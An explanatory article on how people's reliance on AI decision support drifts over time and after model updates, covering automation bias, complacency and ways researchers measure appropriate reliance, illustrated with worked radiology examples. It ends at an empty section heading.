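# How people's reliance on AI decision support changes over time and after model updates

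## What does it mean to rely on an AI adviser, and how can reliance drift?

A decision support system recommends an answer or action to a person, called the operator, who makes the final decision. Banks use these systems to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to mark suspicious areas on scans. With practice, operators learn when the advice is good enough to follow and when they need to check it. This knowledge can go out of date because their own habits change or because someone changes the model. Reliance drift is the growing mismatch between how operators rely on a model and how they should rely on it now.

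### The basic terms

A radiologist in an emergency department might read X-rays for broken bones with an AI that draws a box around each suspected fracture and leaves the image unmarked if it finds none. The radiologist signs the report.

The radiologist's reliance is what she does with the advice: she follows it, checks it or overrides it. Trust is an attitude, and it can differ from reliance. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes what the operator intends to do, and the intention becomes behaviour only if time, workload and effort allow. So the radiologist may think poorly of the software and still accept its boxes at four in the morning with a full waiting room, and a questionnaire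 about trust would not measure that reliance.

Appropriate reliance on an AI adviser means following its advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of how researchers measure reliance, discusses a definition that requires the operator to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. By that standard, a radiologist who accepts all of the AI's advice is not relying on it appropriately, even in a week when it makes no mistakes.

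Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice too much weight and contrary evidence too little. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice. For example, an AI marks a normal growth line in a child's wrist as a fracture, and the radiologist reports one even though the notes say the wrist doesn't hurt. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the AI leaves a hairline fracture unmarked and the radiologist overlooks it too. Both count as over-reliance, but the omission is harder for the radiologist to catch because the screen shows no advice to disagree with.

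Complacency means that an operator monitors a system less closely when it usually works. The radiologist who no longer looks closely at images without a box is complacent, whether or not she has missed a fracture yet. Researchers disagree on whether complacency is distinct from automation bias. Romeo and Conti (2025) describe this dispute in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, and then use the two terms interchangeably. Distinguishing them helps when studying change over time, because monitoring can decline for months before the first error reveals it.

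### Where the ideas came from

Long before present AI, Bainbridge (1983) raised this worry in *Ironies of Automation*. She wrote about process plants where engineers automated what they could and left the operator to watch the controls and take over in an emergency, a job she argued people are badly placed to do. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators will not closely monitor automatic controls that have worked acceptably for a long time, and keeping a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The skills needed to take over also fade from disuse. One of her ironies is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

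Bainbridge reasoned largely from studies of manual control and vigilance. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues set out to count errors by putting professional pilots through simulated flights in which they could make omission and commission errors. They used "automation bias" to mean the errors people make when they use automated cues as a mental shortcut instead of watching and thinking for themselves. Pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more.

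In a companion experiment described in *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka had 80 students track a target, watch gauges and respond to 100 events on a simulated flight display. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid did not announce six of the events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed an average of 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

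Yet the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those who didn't. In a questionnaire afterwards, its users estimated that the aid was about 82% reliable, when it was actually 94% reliable. That underestimate would suggest that they relied on it too little, but their responses to its wrong instructions show that they relied on it too much. This is a good reason to measure reliance by what people do.

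In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as over-reliance on automation and disuse as its neglect or underuse. They found that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms. For example, a radiologist who has dismissed twenty false alarms may dismiss the next alert without checking it. They also defined abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effects on the people who work with the automation. Abuse matters here because it means operators are not solely to blame for poor reliance.

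In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey tried to explain both complacency and automation bias through attention. They found that complacency occurs when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. On this account, the radiologist monitors the AI least well when the phone is ringing and a colleague wants a second opinion, and telling her to trust the AI less would not give her more attention for monitoring it.

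Most of this early work concerned automation that followed fixed rules. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the broadest assessment for current AI in the *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis whose advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that evidence of it in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. Their main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. The bias's size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found little research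 that follows the same users over long periods, and they say this makes it hard to tell a short-term adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change in how people decide.

### What counts as a model update

A model update is any change to the system that can change its advice on the same case. The supplier of the fracture software might retrain the model on new X-rays or replace it with one built differently. Smaller changes count too. If the software draws a box whenever its score for a fracture passes a threshold, lowering that threshold will produce more boxes, with fewer missed fractures and more false alarms, even though the model is unchanged. An adviser built on a language model also works from a prompt, which contains standing instructions written by the supplier or the hospital, and adding one line that asks for more caution can change its recommendations.

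Any of these changes can happen unannounced. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can alter it without telling the hospital, and the radiologist then gets advice from a different model in the same program.

Accuracy can also change without an update, for instance when the hospital buys an X-ray machine whose images differ from those the model was trained on. Lee and See say trust has high temporal specificity when it follows moment-to-moment changes in what the automation can do, and low temporal specificity when it reflects only long-term changes. Trust that adjusts slowly serves a radiologist well while the model's accuracy is stable, but badly just after that accuracy changes, with or without an update.

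### Three ways reliance can drift

The operator's behaviour may change while the model stays the same. After half a year of good advice, the radiologist looks at unmarked images more quickly, much as Bainbridge would have predicted. Reliance can also fall. Romeo and Conti note that failures, especially the first, can erode trust sharply, so one false alarm may lead her to dismiss correct boxes for weeks. If she instead learns that the AI does poorly on children's wrists and starts checking those more carefully, her reliance has improved rather than drifted. An observer may not be able to tell this improvement from drift by watching her work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI agents, notes that a user can keep reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention, and that researchers understand little about how the quality of oversight changes during continued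 use.

The model may change while the operator's habits stay the same. The radiologist built her mental model of the AI, her beliefs about where it is right and where it errs, from the old version. If that version was weak on wrists and the new one is reliable on wrists but weak on ankles, she will keep checking wrists when she should now be checking ankles. Updates differ in how much of this mismatch they cause. A compatible update makes no errors on cases the earlier model got right, so the cases she had learned to trust are as safe as before.

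Skitka's averages give a rough idea of how much the aid helped and harmed accuracy. It gave its users about 11 extra correct responses on the 88 events where it worked, and lost them about 6 on the 12 where it failed. The aid therefore failed on about one event in eight. If it had failed on about one in five and the students had kept exactly the same habits, the losses would have cancelled out the gains. Nobody tested this, and some of the students would presumably have noticed that the aid was worse.

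Whether people notice depends a good deal on feedback. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants saw the correct answer to each question and adjusted their reliance to the model's accuracy within a few rounds. The paper cautions that such prompt, clear feedback may be uncommon in real life. The radiologist may learn of a missed fracture weeks later, when the patient comes back, or never, if the patient goes to another hospital.

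Finally, the user and the AI may both change at once, which is probably normal in any workplace that keeps an AI tool for a few years. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a simple computer simulation in which a user, at each step, does a task alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or uses the AI and verifies its answer. The outcome changes the user's belief about the AI, and that belief shapes the next choice. In a loop like this, an update would affect outcomes first and the user's behaviour only after some delay. If the radiologist was already growing complacent when the update arrived, a later rise in errors could come from the complacency or the update, and the error count alone is not enough to separate the two.

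### Why a steady rate of agreement can hide all three

Hospitals can most easily log how often the radiologist's report agrees with the AI, but agreement is only part of reliance because it leaves out whether the advice was right. The invented numbers below show how much the accuracy of the advice can matter. Each row covers 1,000 X-rays. Every image either has a fracture or does not, so overriding a wrong answer always gives a right one.

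| Situation | AI right | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Total followed | Radiologist's final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 900 | 870 | 30 | 900 | 940 |
| Only the radiologist has changed | 900 | 835 | 65 | 900 | 870 |
| Only the model has changed | 900 | 820 | 80 | 900 | 840 |
| Both have changed | 940 | 850 | 50 | 900 | 860 |

The radiologist follows the AI 900 times in every row, so a log of agreement would look the same throughout. At the start, 70 of her 100 overrides correct a mistake. When only she has changed, she overrides with less care, and only 35 do. When only the model has changed, its accuracy is the same but its errors now fall on images she isn't in the habit of checking, and only 20 do. When both have changed, the model has improved and she should follow it more often than before, so her unchanged rate is a sign that something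 is wrong.

A change in how often people follow an AI's advice is no easier to interpret than the rate at a single point in time. For example, a radiologist who starts following the AI more often is right to do so if the model has improved, but the same change is dangerous if it happens because the radiologist is tired.

### Is "reliance drift" an established term?

"Reliance drift" does not appear to be an established term. Researchers write about trust dynamics, complacency or miscalibration, each of which describes part of the problem. Trust dynamics concern an attitude. Complacency implies that the cause is the operator's monitoring, which is the wrong explanation when a supplier has replaced the model. Miscalibration comes closest, since Lee and See use calibration to mean the match between trust and what the automation can do. But it describes a mismatch at a given moment without indicating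 how it arose, and it also refers primarily to trust rather than behaviour.

The closest existing term is "behavioral drift", from *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026). It covers changes in what people delegate to an AI and how they verify its output, but it also covers changes in their information seeking and in decisions well outside the conversation, and it starts from changes in the user's own thinking. It would not cover a radiologist who works exactly as she did last year with a model that has since changed. "Reliance drift" is a convenient name, useful mainly because it includes her case as well as that of a user who becomes complacent.

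## How is automation bias measured?

To measure automation bias, researchers need to know what the operator would have decided without the advice. A radiologist who reports a fracture that the AI also marked may have found it herself, and her final report doesn't show whether she did. In most experiments, researchers therefore ask participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's.

### The standard design

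The experimenter picks X-rays for which later scans have shown whether the bone is broken. A radiologist looks at each X-ray without the AI's advice and answers "fracture" or "no fracture". She then sees the advice and either keeps or changes her answer. For each case, the experimenter records whether her first answer, the advice and her final answer were right.

Psychologists used this design to study advice between people before they applied it to AI. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned it into a pair of measures and tested them on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was right about 86% of such reviews, but the researchers chose 16 for the test so that it was right on exactly half. This gave them plenty of wrong advice to study, but it also made the AI much less accurate than usual, so the results are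 better evidence of how people handle disagreement with an AI than of how they ordinarily use one.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice agree. If a radiologist answers "fracture", sees the AI's box around the same spot and answers "fracture" again, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on her own judgment.

Researchers have not settled on names for the remaining outcomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists "under-reliance", "incorrect self-reliance" and "detrimental self-reliance" as labels for starting out wrong and rejecting correct advice. Some researchers call switching from a wrong answer to correct advice "beneficial over-reliance", although a good user of advice would make that switch. Anyone comparing two studies has to check which outcomes each one counted.

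### A worked example

Suppose the radiologist reads 200 X-rays in this way. Her first answer and the AI's are both right in 115 cases, only the AI's is right in 45, only hers is right in 25, and neither is right in 15. Alone, she would have scored 70% (140 of 200) and the AI 80% (160 of 200).

She then sees the advice. In the 45 cases where only the AI was right, she adopts its answer 36 times. In the 25 where only she was right, she keeps her answer 15 times and switches 10 times. Where she and the AI agreed, she changes nothing. Her final score is 115 + 36 + 15 = 166, or 83%, which is higher than both her own initial score and the AI's.

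| Measure | What it counts | Out of | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the advice | All cases | 176 of 200, or 88% |
| Switch rate | First answers changed to match the advice | Cases where the first answer and the advice differed | 46 of 70, or 66% |
| Relative AI reliance | Cases that end right | Cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right | 36 of 45, or 0.80 |
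| Relative self-reliance | Cases that end right | Cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong | 15 of 25, or 0.60 |

The last two rows are measures from Schemmer and colleagues. Someone who used advice perfectly would score 1 on both. Someone who always followed the AI would score 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw the advice without explanations scored about 0.30 on relative AI reliance and 0.72 on relative self-reliance. They mostly stuck to their first answers, and their accuracy with the AI (54%) was no better than without it (56%).

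For answers on a scale, such as a percentage or a price, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI's estimate is 40%, and she settles on 30%, the weight is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The formula is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice, because it divides by zero. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice and above 1 if she overshoots it. Many researchers set negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which can hide strong reactions. For yes-or-no answers, the weight in each disagreement can only be 0 or 1, so its average is the switch rate.

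### Why the denominator matters

The radiologist changed a right answer to a wrong one 10 times. That is 5% of all 200 cases, 7% of the 140 cases she first had right, 25% of the 40 cases in which the AI was wrong, and 40% of the 25 cases in which she was first right and the AI was wrong. All four percentages are correct, and any of them could be loosely called "the automation bias rate". A hospital that wants to know how many patients the problem affects needs the 5%, while the 40% measures how well the radiologist resists wrong advice.

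Researchers calculate the switch rate in two ways. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on people who overrate their own ability, divides the number of switches by the number of initial disagreements, which gives 66% here. Other researchers divide by the total number of cases, which gives 23%.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one common DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells.

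The experts made 560 estimates with the AI and moved to its side of the 25% line in only 67 of them. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a right answer in 38. Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is 38 divided by 560 and corresponds to the 5% in the example above. The rate must be higher among only the cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong, since there were fewer than 560 of those.

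The AI still helped on average. Without time pressure, the experts' mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Presumably many small adjustments improved their estimates without moving them across the cutoff.

The experts worked under time pressure, with a ten-second countdown, on half of the images in each round. They abandoned a right answer 19 times both with and without the countdown, a rate of 7%, but their mean error in those cases was 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more common. The gap in mean error could be chance, because there were only 19 cases on each side and the errors varied widely. Their better evidence is a version of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1, which they calculated over nearly all the estimates. It rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure,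 a statistically significant difference.

Another weakness of the experiment is that every participant worked alone first and with the AI second. Experts' judgments of these images vary, so in some of the 38 reversals the expert's estimate might have crossed the cutoff on a second look even without the AI. A control group that estimated the images twice without AI would have shown how many.

### What agreement leaves out

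Besides ignoring whether the advice was right, the agreement rate includes cases in which people had already reached the AI's answer on their own.

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed four medical studies in which clinicians answered before and after seeing an AI's advice. It reports more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians, though the samples it describes add up to 314 clinicians. One of its measures, the influence index, is the agreement between the clinicians' final answers and the AI's advice, corrected for agreement expected by chance, minus the same figure for their first answers. A value of zero means that seeing the advice brought the clinicians no closer to it.

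Two groups can agree with an AI about equally often even when its advice influences them to different degrees. Radiologists who read knee scans ended up agreeing with the AI in 71% of cases, and orthopaedists who looked for spinal fractures in 72%. But the radiologists changed only 6% of their answers after seeing the advice, while the orthopaedists changed 24%. The influence index was 0.00 for the radiologists and 0.27 for the orthopaedists, though the second figure is uncertain because it is based on seven people and 12 images.

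Working alone, the radiologists were right 79% of the time and the AI was right 80%, so each could have corrected many of the other's mistakes. But the radiologists usually kept their own answer when they were wrong and the AI was right, so their low figure does not show good judgement.

Campagner and colleagues also measure automation bias as an odds ratio. They divide the odds that a case ends with the person abandoning a right answer for wrong advice by the odds that it ends with the person rejecting wrong advice and staying right. They interpret a value near or below 1 as no significant sign of automation bias. The radiologist in the worked example, who followed wrong advice over her own right answer 10 times and rejected it 15 times, would score 0.65. By this standard she shows no clear bias, although wrong advice overturned her right answer in 40% of the cases where it could. The threshold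 is lenient, because a ratio of 1 means that people who start with a right answer follow wrong advice about as often as they reject it.

They prefer the odds ratio partly because its formula uses all 200 cases, while relative self-reliance uses only 25. But the other 175 cases don't show how the radiologist responds when the AI contradicts her correct answer. With 25 such cases, her score of 0.60 has an uncertainty range of roughly 0.4 to 0.8, whichever formula the researcher uses.

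### Following more, or judging better

An operator's reliance on advice can change because she becomes more willing to follow advice of any quality, or because she gets better at telling right advice from wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how well people pick out a faint signal from noise, has a separate measure for each.

The calculation starts with the rates at which she follows right and wrong advice. In the example, these are 0.80 and 0.40, counting only disagreements. The function z converts each rate into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Here the positions are 0.84 and −0.25.

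sensitivity = z(rate of following right advice) − z(rate of following wrong advice) = 1.09

criterion = −½ × (the sum of the same two values) = −0.29

In signal detection analysis, a sensitivity of zero means the user follows wrong advice as readily as right advice, and higher values mean she tells them apart better. A negative criterion means she leans towards following advice. The method assumes that her impressions of right and wrong advice are normally distributed with equal spread. It also needs a correction when her rate of following either right or wrong advice is exactly 0 or 1, which happens often with few cases.

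The next table adds two invented changes to the worked example. In the second column, the radiologist follows advice more readily and adopts 41 of the 45 right answers and 15 of the 25 wrong ones. In the third column, she responds to disagreement as she did originally, but the supplier has improved the AI. Her first answer and the AI's are now both right in 130 cases, only the AI's is right in 50, only hers is right in 10, and neither is right in 10.

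| | At first | She follows more readily | The AI has improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Agreement rate | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Switch rate | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Right answers overturned, of all cases | 5% | 7.5% | 2% |
| Sensitivity | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Criterion | −0.29 | −0.80 | −0.29 |
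| Final answers right | 83% | 83% | 88% |

Agreement rises by about the same amount in both new columns, in one because the radiologist has become more compliant and in the other because the AI makes fewer mistakes. The switch rate also rises in both. It rises when the AI improves because the AI is then right in a larger share of its disagreements with the radiologist, and she was already more likely to switch when it was right.

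When the AI improves, the share of all cases in which a radiologist gives up a right answer falls from 5% to 2%. A hospital that tracked only this figure might conclude that its radiologists had become more careful. But the figure falls because they see fewer wrong boxes, and each wrong box is as likely to mislead them as before.

In the second column, she follows the AI more readily, which gains her five right answers and loses her five others. Her score stays at 83%, so accuracy alone does not show the change, even though the errors caused by the AI rise by half. The two ratios and the criterion do show it if there are enough cases. With 25 chances to be misled in each period, a fall in relative self-reliance from 0.60 to 0.40 could easily be chance.

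Researchers can apply the same distinction when they have no first answers. *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) uses only the advice and the final yes-or-no decision. Suppose an AI is right in 70% of cases and a person cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If she follows it 70% of the time, she should be right in 58% of cases: 49% from following right advice (0.7 × 0.7) and 9% from overriding wrong advice (0.3 × 0.3). If she follows it every time, she will be right in 70% of cases, a gain of 12 points, even though she is no better at judging the advice.

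In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice from an AI that combines several types of input, explanations raised the share of cases that participants handled appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But explanations changed how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice by about the same amount, with no significant difference between the two. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, a distinction that matters for any feature or training course that claims to improve reliance.

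Schoeffer and colleagues also show that people who follow an AI too rarely can't outperform it, no matter how well they choose which answers to override. If an AI is right 90% of the time, someone who follows it in fewer than 80% of cases must override more correct answers than wrong ones, so her accuracy falls below the AI's.

### Comparing people with the best possible decision

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much better the operator could have done, which the measures described so far do not show. It compares the operator with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, first answer and advice, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right.

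In studies, people with an AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. This suggests that people rely on the AI too little, since they would have scored higher by always following it. Yet when researchers in some of these studies count the individual errors, most come from people accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance causes this contradiction because it combines how often people follow the AI with how well they choose when to follow it.

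They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the final answer is the AI's. In the worked example it is 46 out of 70. They then calculate three scores to set beside the operator's own:

- The baseline is the score from always following whichever of the two is better overall. Here that means the AI, with 160 right answers.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score from choosing case by case. If the X-rays held enough clues to settle every disagreement, it would be 185, since only the 15 cases where neither was right would be lost.
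- The third score belongs to an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the operator did. With 46 switches to make, she would take the 45 good ones and one bad one and score 184.

The distance from the baseline to the benchmark, here 25 cases, is the most that combining the two could add. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the operator's reliance level) ÷ (benchmark − baseline) = 1 ÷ 25 = 4%

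discrimination loss = (best score at that level − operator's score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline) = 18 ÷ 25 = 72%

By these figures, the radiologist follows the AI almost exactly as often as she should, but in the wrong cases. Urging her to trust it less, or more, would achieve very little, because she needs help recognizing which boxes to doubt.

The weak point is the benchmark, because nobody knows exactly how much an X-ray reveals about whether the AI is right. If it revealed nothing, the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in all 70 disagreements, since the AI is right in 45 of them. The radiologist followed it in 46, which would then count as serious under-reliance instead of slight over-reliance. Her score of 166 is higher than the 160 she would have got by always following the AI, so unless she was lucky, the X-rays do contain some useful information. The true benchmark probably lies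 between 166 and 185. Guo and colleagues handle this uncertainty by calculating an upper limit, treating every case as fully predictable, and a lower limit, grouping similar cases and finding what would have worked best for each group.

They applied the method to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a US law school entrance test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they led people to rely too much on the AI. The new analysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would, but found that this reduced their performance very little, and that nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on.

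In another of the experiments, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from their answers. So that experiment could not have shown people and AI doing better together than the AI alone.

Campagner and colleagues object that this approach leaves out the rejection of wrong advice. The objection is fair if researchers report only the reliance level. But failing to reject wrong advice increases an operator's discrimination loss, so the two losses together cover it.

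### Asking for a first answer changes behaviour

Most of these measures need a first answer, given before the person sees the AI's advice, and asking for one may change the behaviour being measured. In many workplaces, radiologists see the image and the AI's boxes together. If they have to answer first, they examine the whole image, form a view and then have a reason to defend it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), in its summary of earlier research, lists asking people to decide before they see the advice among the methods that reduce over-reliance. Experiments that ask for a first answer may therefore underestimate automation bias in practice.

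The size of the effect is uncertain. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some made a prediction before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's prediction from the start. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups.

The two-week gap in the pathology experiment makes it harder for people to remember and defend their first answer, but it also allows ordinary variation between readings to affect the results. Researchers can instead randomly assign some people to receive advice and others to receive none, then compare the groups. This avoids asking anyone twice, but it shows only how much the advice changed the group's answers, not which person changed which answer.

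Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, took this approach in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that their language model nearly always got them wrong. Because the advice was bad, a fall in "I don't know" answers was harmful, whereas with good advice it would have been hard to interpret, since following the AI would have been sensible.

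In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a repeat of the experiment, the rates were 44% and 3%. Among participants whose pay did not depend on accuracy, the share of right answers was 27.5% without the AI and 9.2% with it. People with the AI gave more answers but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced right answers they would otherwise have given. They were also more confident, averaging 76 out of 100 compared with 30 for people without the AI in the one experiment that asked about confidence.

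Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In the fourth experiment, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. With this incentive, participants who had the AI consulted it less often, and their share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. The rate at which they declined to answer rose from 2% to 8%, but people with the same incentive and no AI declined 41% of the time. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, and participants who weren't paid for accuracy declined only 1% of the time.

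The standard design would miss much of this harm. A radiologist who is unsure about an X-ray can order another scan. If wrong advice persuades her to report "no fracture" instead, she has given up a sensible doubt, but relative self-reliance does not count the case because she had no correct initial answer to abandon. To detect such cases, an experiment has to let people withhold an answer both before and after they see the advice, and record when they switch from withholding to answering.

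These experiments could not measure under-reliance because the AI's advice was wrong by design. Someone who distrusted all AI and ignored every answer would have done well. Marcoccia and colleagues also note that nobody has tested whether people give up answering "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right.

Measuring confidence may have changed people's behaviour in their third experiment, the only one that asked about confidence after each question. People without AI or payment declined to answer only 17% of the time, compared with 32% to 44% in the other four experiments. The researchers suspected that the extra question had encouraged people to guess, and dropped it from the next experiment.

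### Missed problems and questionnaires

Omission errors are harder to measure than commission errors because measuring them requires cases in which the AI failed to flag a real problem, and many experiments contain none. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reported automation bias rates of 3.9% among people at the US Military Academy and 9.0% among the general public. Both rates cover only commission errors, since every participant saw a recommendation before having the chance to revise an answer. According to the paper, its design could not assess omissions.

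Such cases are also rare in ordinary work. If 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a fracture and the AI finds 90 of them, that leaves ten unmarked fractures for the radiologist to find. If she overlooks three, her true miss rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Researchers can add more of these seeded cases to her work. They also need a comparison group without AI, as Skitka had in the flight experiment, because the radiologist would have missed some of the fractures anyway.

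Asking participants for an answer before they see the AI's advice makes omission errors especially hard to measure. Complacency leads people to search an image less thoroughly when the AI has not marked it, but participants who first read every image alone have already searched it. A better way to measure omission errors is therefore to show one group the advice from the start and give a separate group no advice.

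Questionnaires measure trust, which predicts reliance only moderately, but they are cheap and easy to repeat every month when following people over time. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more trust in the AI followed its advice more, but reported trust accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. In the hotel-review experiment, explanations raised relative AI reliance from 0.30 to 0.39, while average trust barely changed, from 4.45 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale.

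## Why would people check an AI differently as they gain experience?

As an operator gains experience, she gets a better idea of how often the AI is wrong, which changes how much of her time a check is worth. Experience can also mislead her, because she may have seen too few cases, given too much weight to the first few, or failed to learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI. Laboratory evidence supports each explanation, but most of it comes from single sessions.

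### What a check is worth

Suppose a check takes the radiologist 2 minutes and catches 80% of the AI's errors, and each error she misses costs 60 minutes later. A check then saves her, on average, the error rate × 0.8 × 60 minutes. That exceeds the 2 minutes it takes only if

error rate > 2 ÷ (0.8 × 60) = 4.2%

If she can't guess which outputs are wrong, she should check everything from an AI with a 10% error rate and nothing from one with a 2% error rate. This assumes that a missed error is as bad as losing an hour, but many missed fractures are worse. If a missed error is as bad as losing ten hours, the error rate above which she should check falls from 4% to 0.4%.

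The table shows the cheapest policy for 100 outputs at the original price of 60 minutes.

| AI's error rate | Cheapest policy | Minutes spent checking | Errors missed | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Check everything | 200 | 2 | 320 |
| 4% | Check nothing | 0 | 4 | 240 |
| 2% | Check nothing | 0 | 2 | 120 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 4%, the radiologist misses twice as many errors, but the total cost falls by a quarter. Someone who counted only missed errors would conclude that the better AI had made her worse at her job.

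In an early study of this problem, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua formally models a recruiter who gets an AI's signal about whether a candidate is good. She can decide on the signal alone or investigate the candidate, which guarantees a correct decision but takes effort that lowers her payoff by C. A correct decision is worth 1 to her, and C is less than one half. She investigates only if, after the signal, the probability that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C. With C at 0.1, for example, she investigates candidates whose chances of being good are between 10% and 90%. A more precise AI puts more candidates outside that range, so she investigates fewer.

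In this model, the recruiter makes no mistakes with a useless AI, because she investigates everyone, or with a perfect AI. She makes mistakes with anything in between, so improving a poor AI lowers accuracy at first. The model assumes that effort guarantees a correct decision. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this isn't true in real life, but argues that the tension would remain without the assumption. In the model, a better AI never leaves the recruiter worse off, because the effort she saves is worth at least as much to her as the accuracy she gives up, but it can hurt her employer, who needs the accuracy and gains nothing from her saved effort.

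Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software job, judging candidates only on mathematical ability. The applications were based on records from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so every candidate had a known score. Recruiters worked with a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and they knew which they had. Those with better AI were less accurate than those with weaker AI. They spent less time on each application and more often took the recommended candidate. Recruiters with the weaker AI also got better at working with it during the task.

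Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, asks whether it is better for the human not to pay attention. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, it would have been better for recruiters with the perfect AI, who could make mistakes only by overriding it. Dell'Acqua found that the results came largely from the more experienced recruiters, whose independent judgment improved on the weaker AI's advice but did harm when the AI was perfect. The experiment therefore combines two problems, too little effort with a good AI and too much independence from a perfect one. Because the recruiters knew from the start how good their AI was, the comparison shows that people adjust their effort to an AI's stated quality, but not that their effort fades as they use it.

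People who weigh the effort of checking against its benefits should also take more care when they have more at stake. *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) tested this with online workers who looked for fake reviews, a task on which they normally have little to lose, and found that performance pressure improved their decisions with an AI. It also matters who bears the consequences of a mistake. If the radiologist loses only 10 of the 60 minutes to a missed fracture and her colleagues lose the rest, checking saves her time only when the AI is wrong more than 25% of the time, so she could rationally check far less than the hospital needs.

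### How little a good record proves

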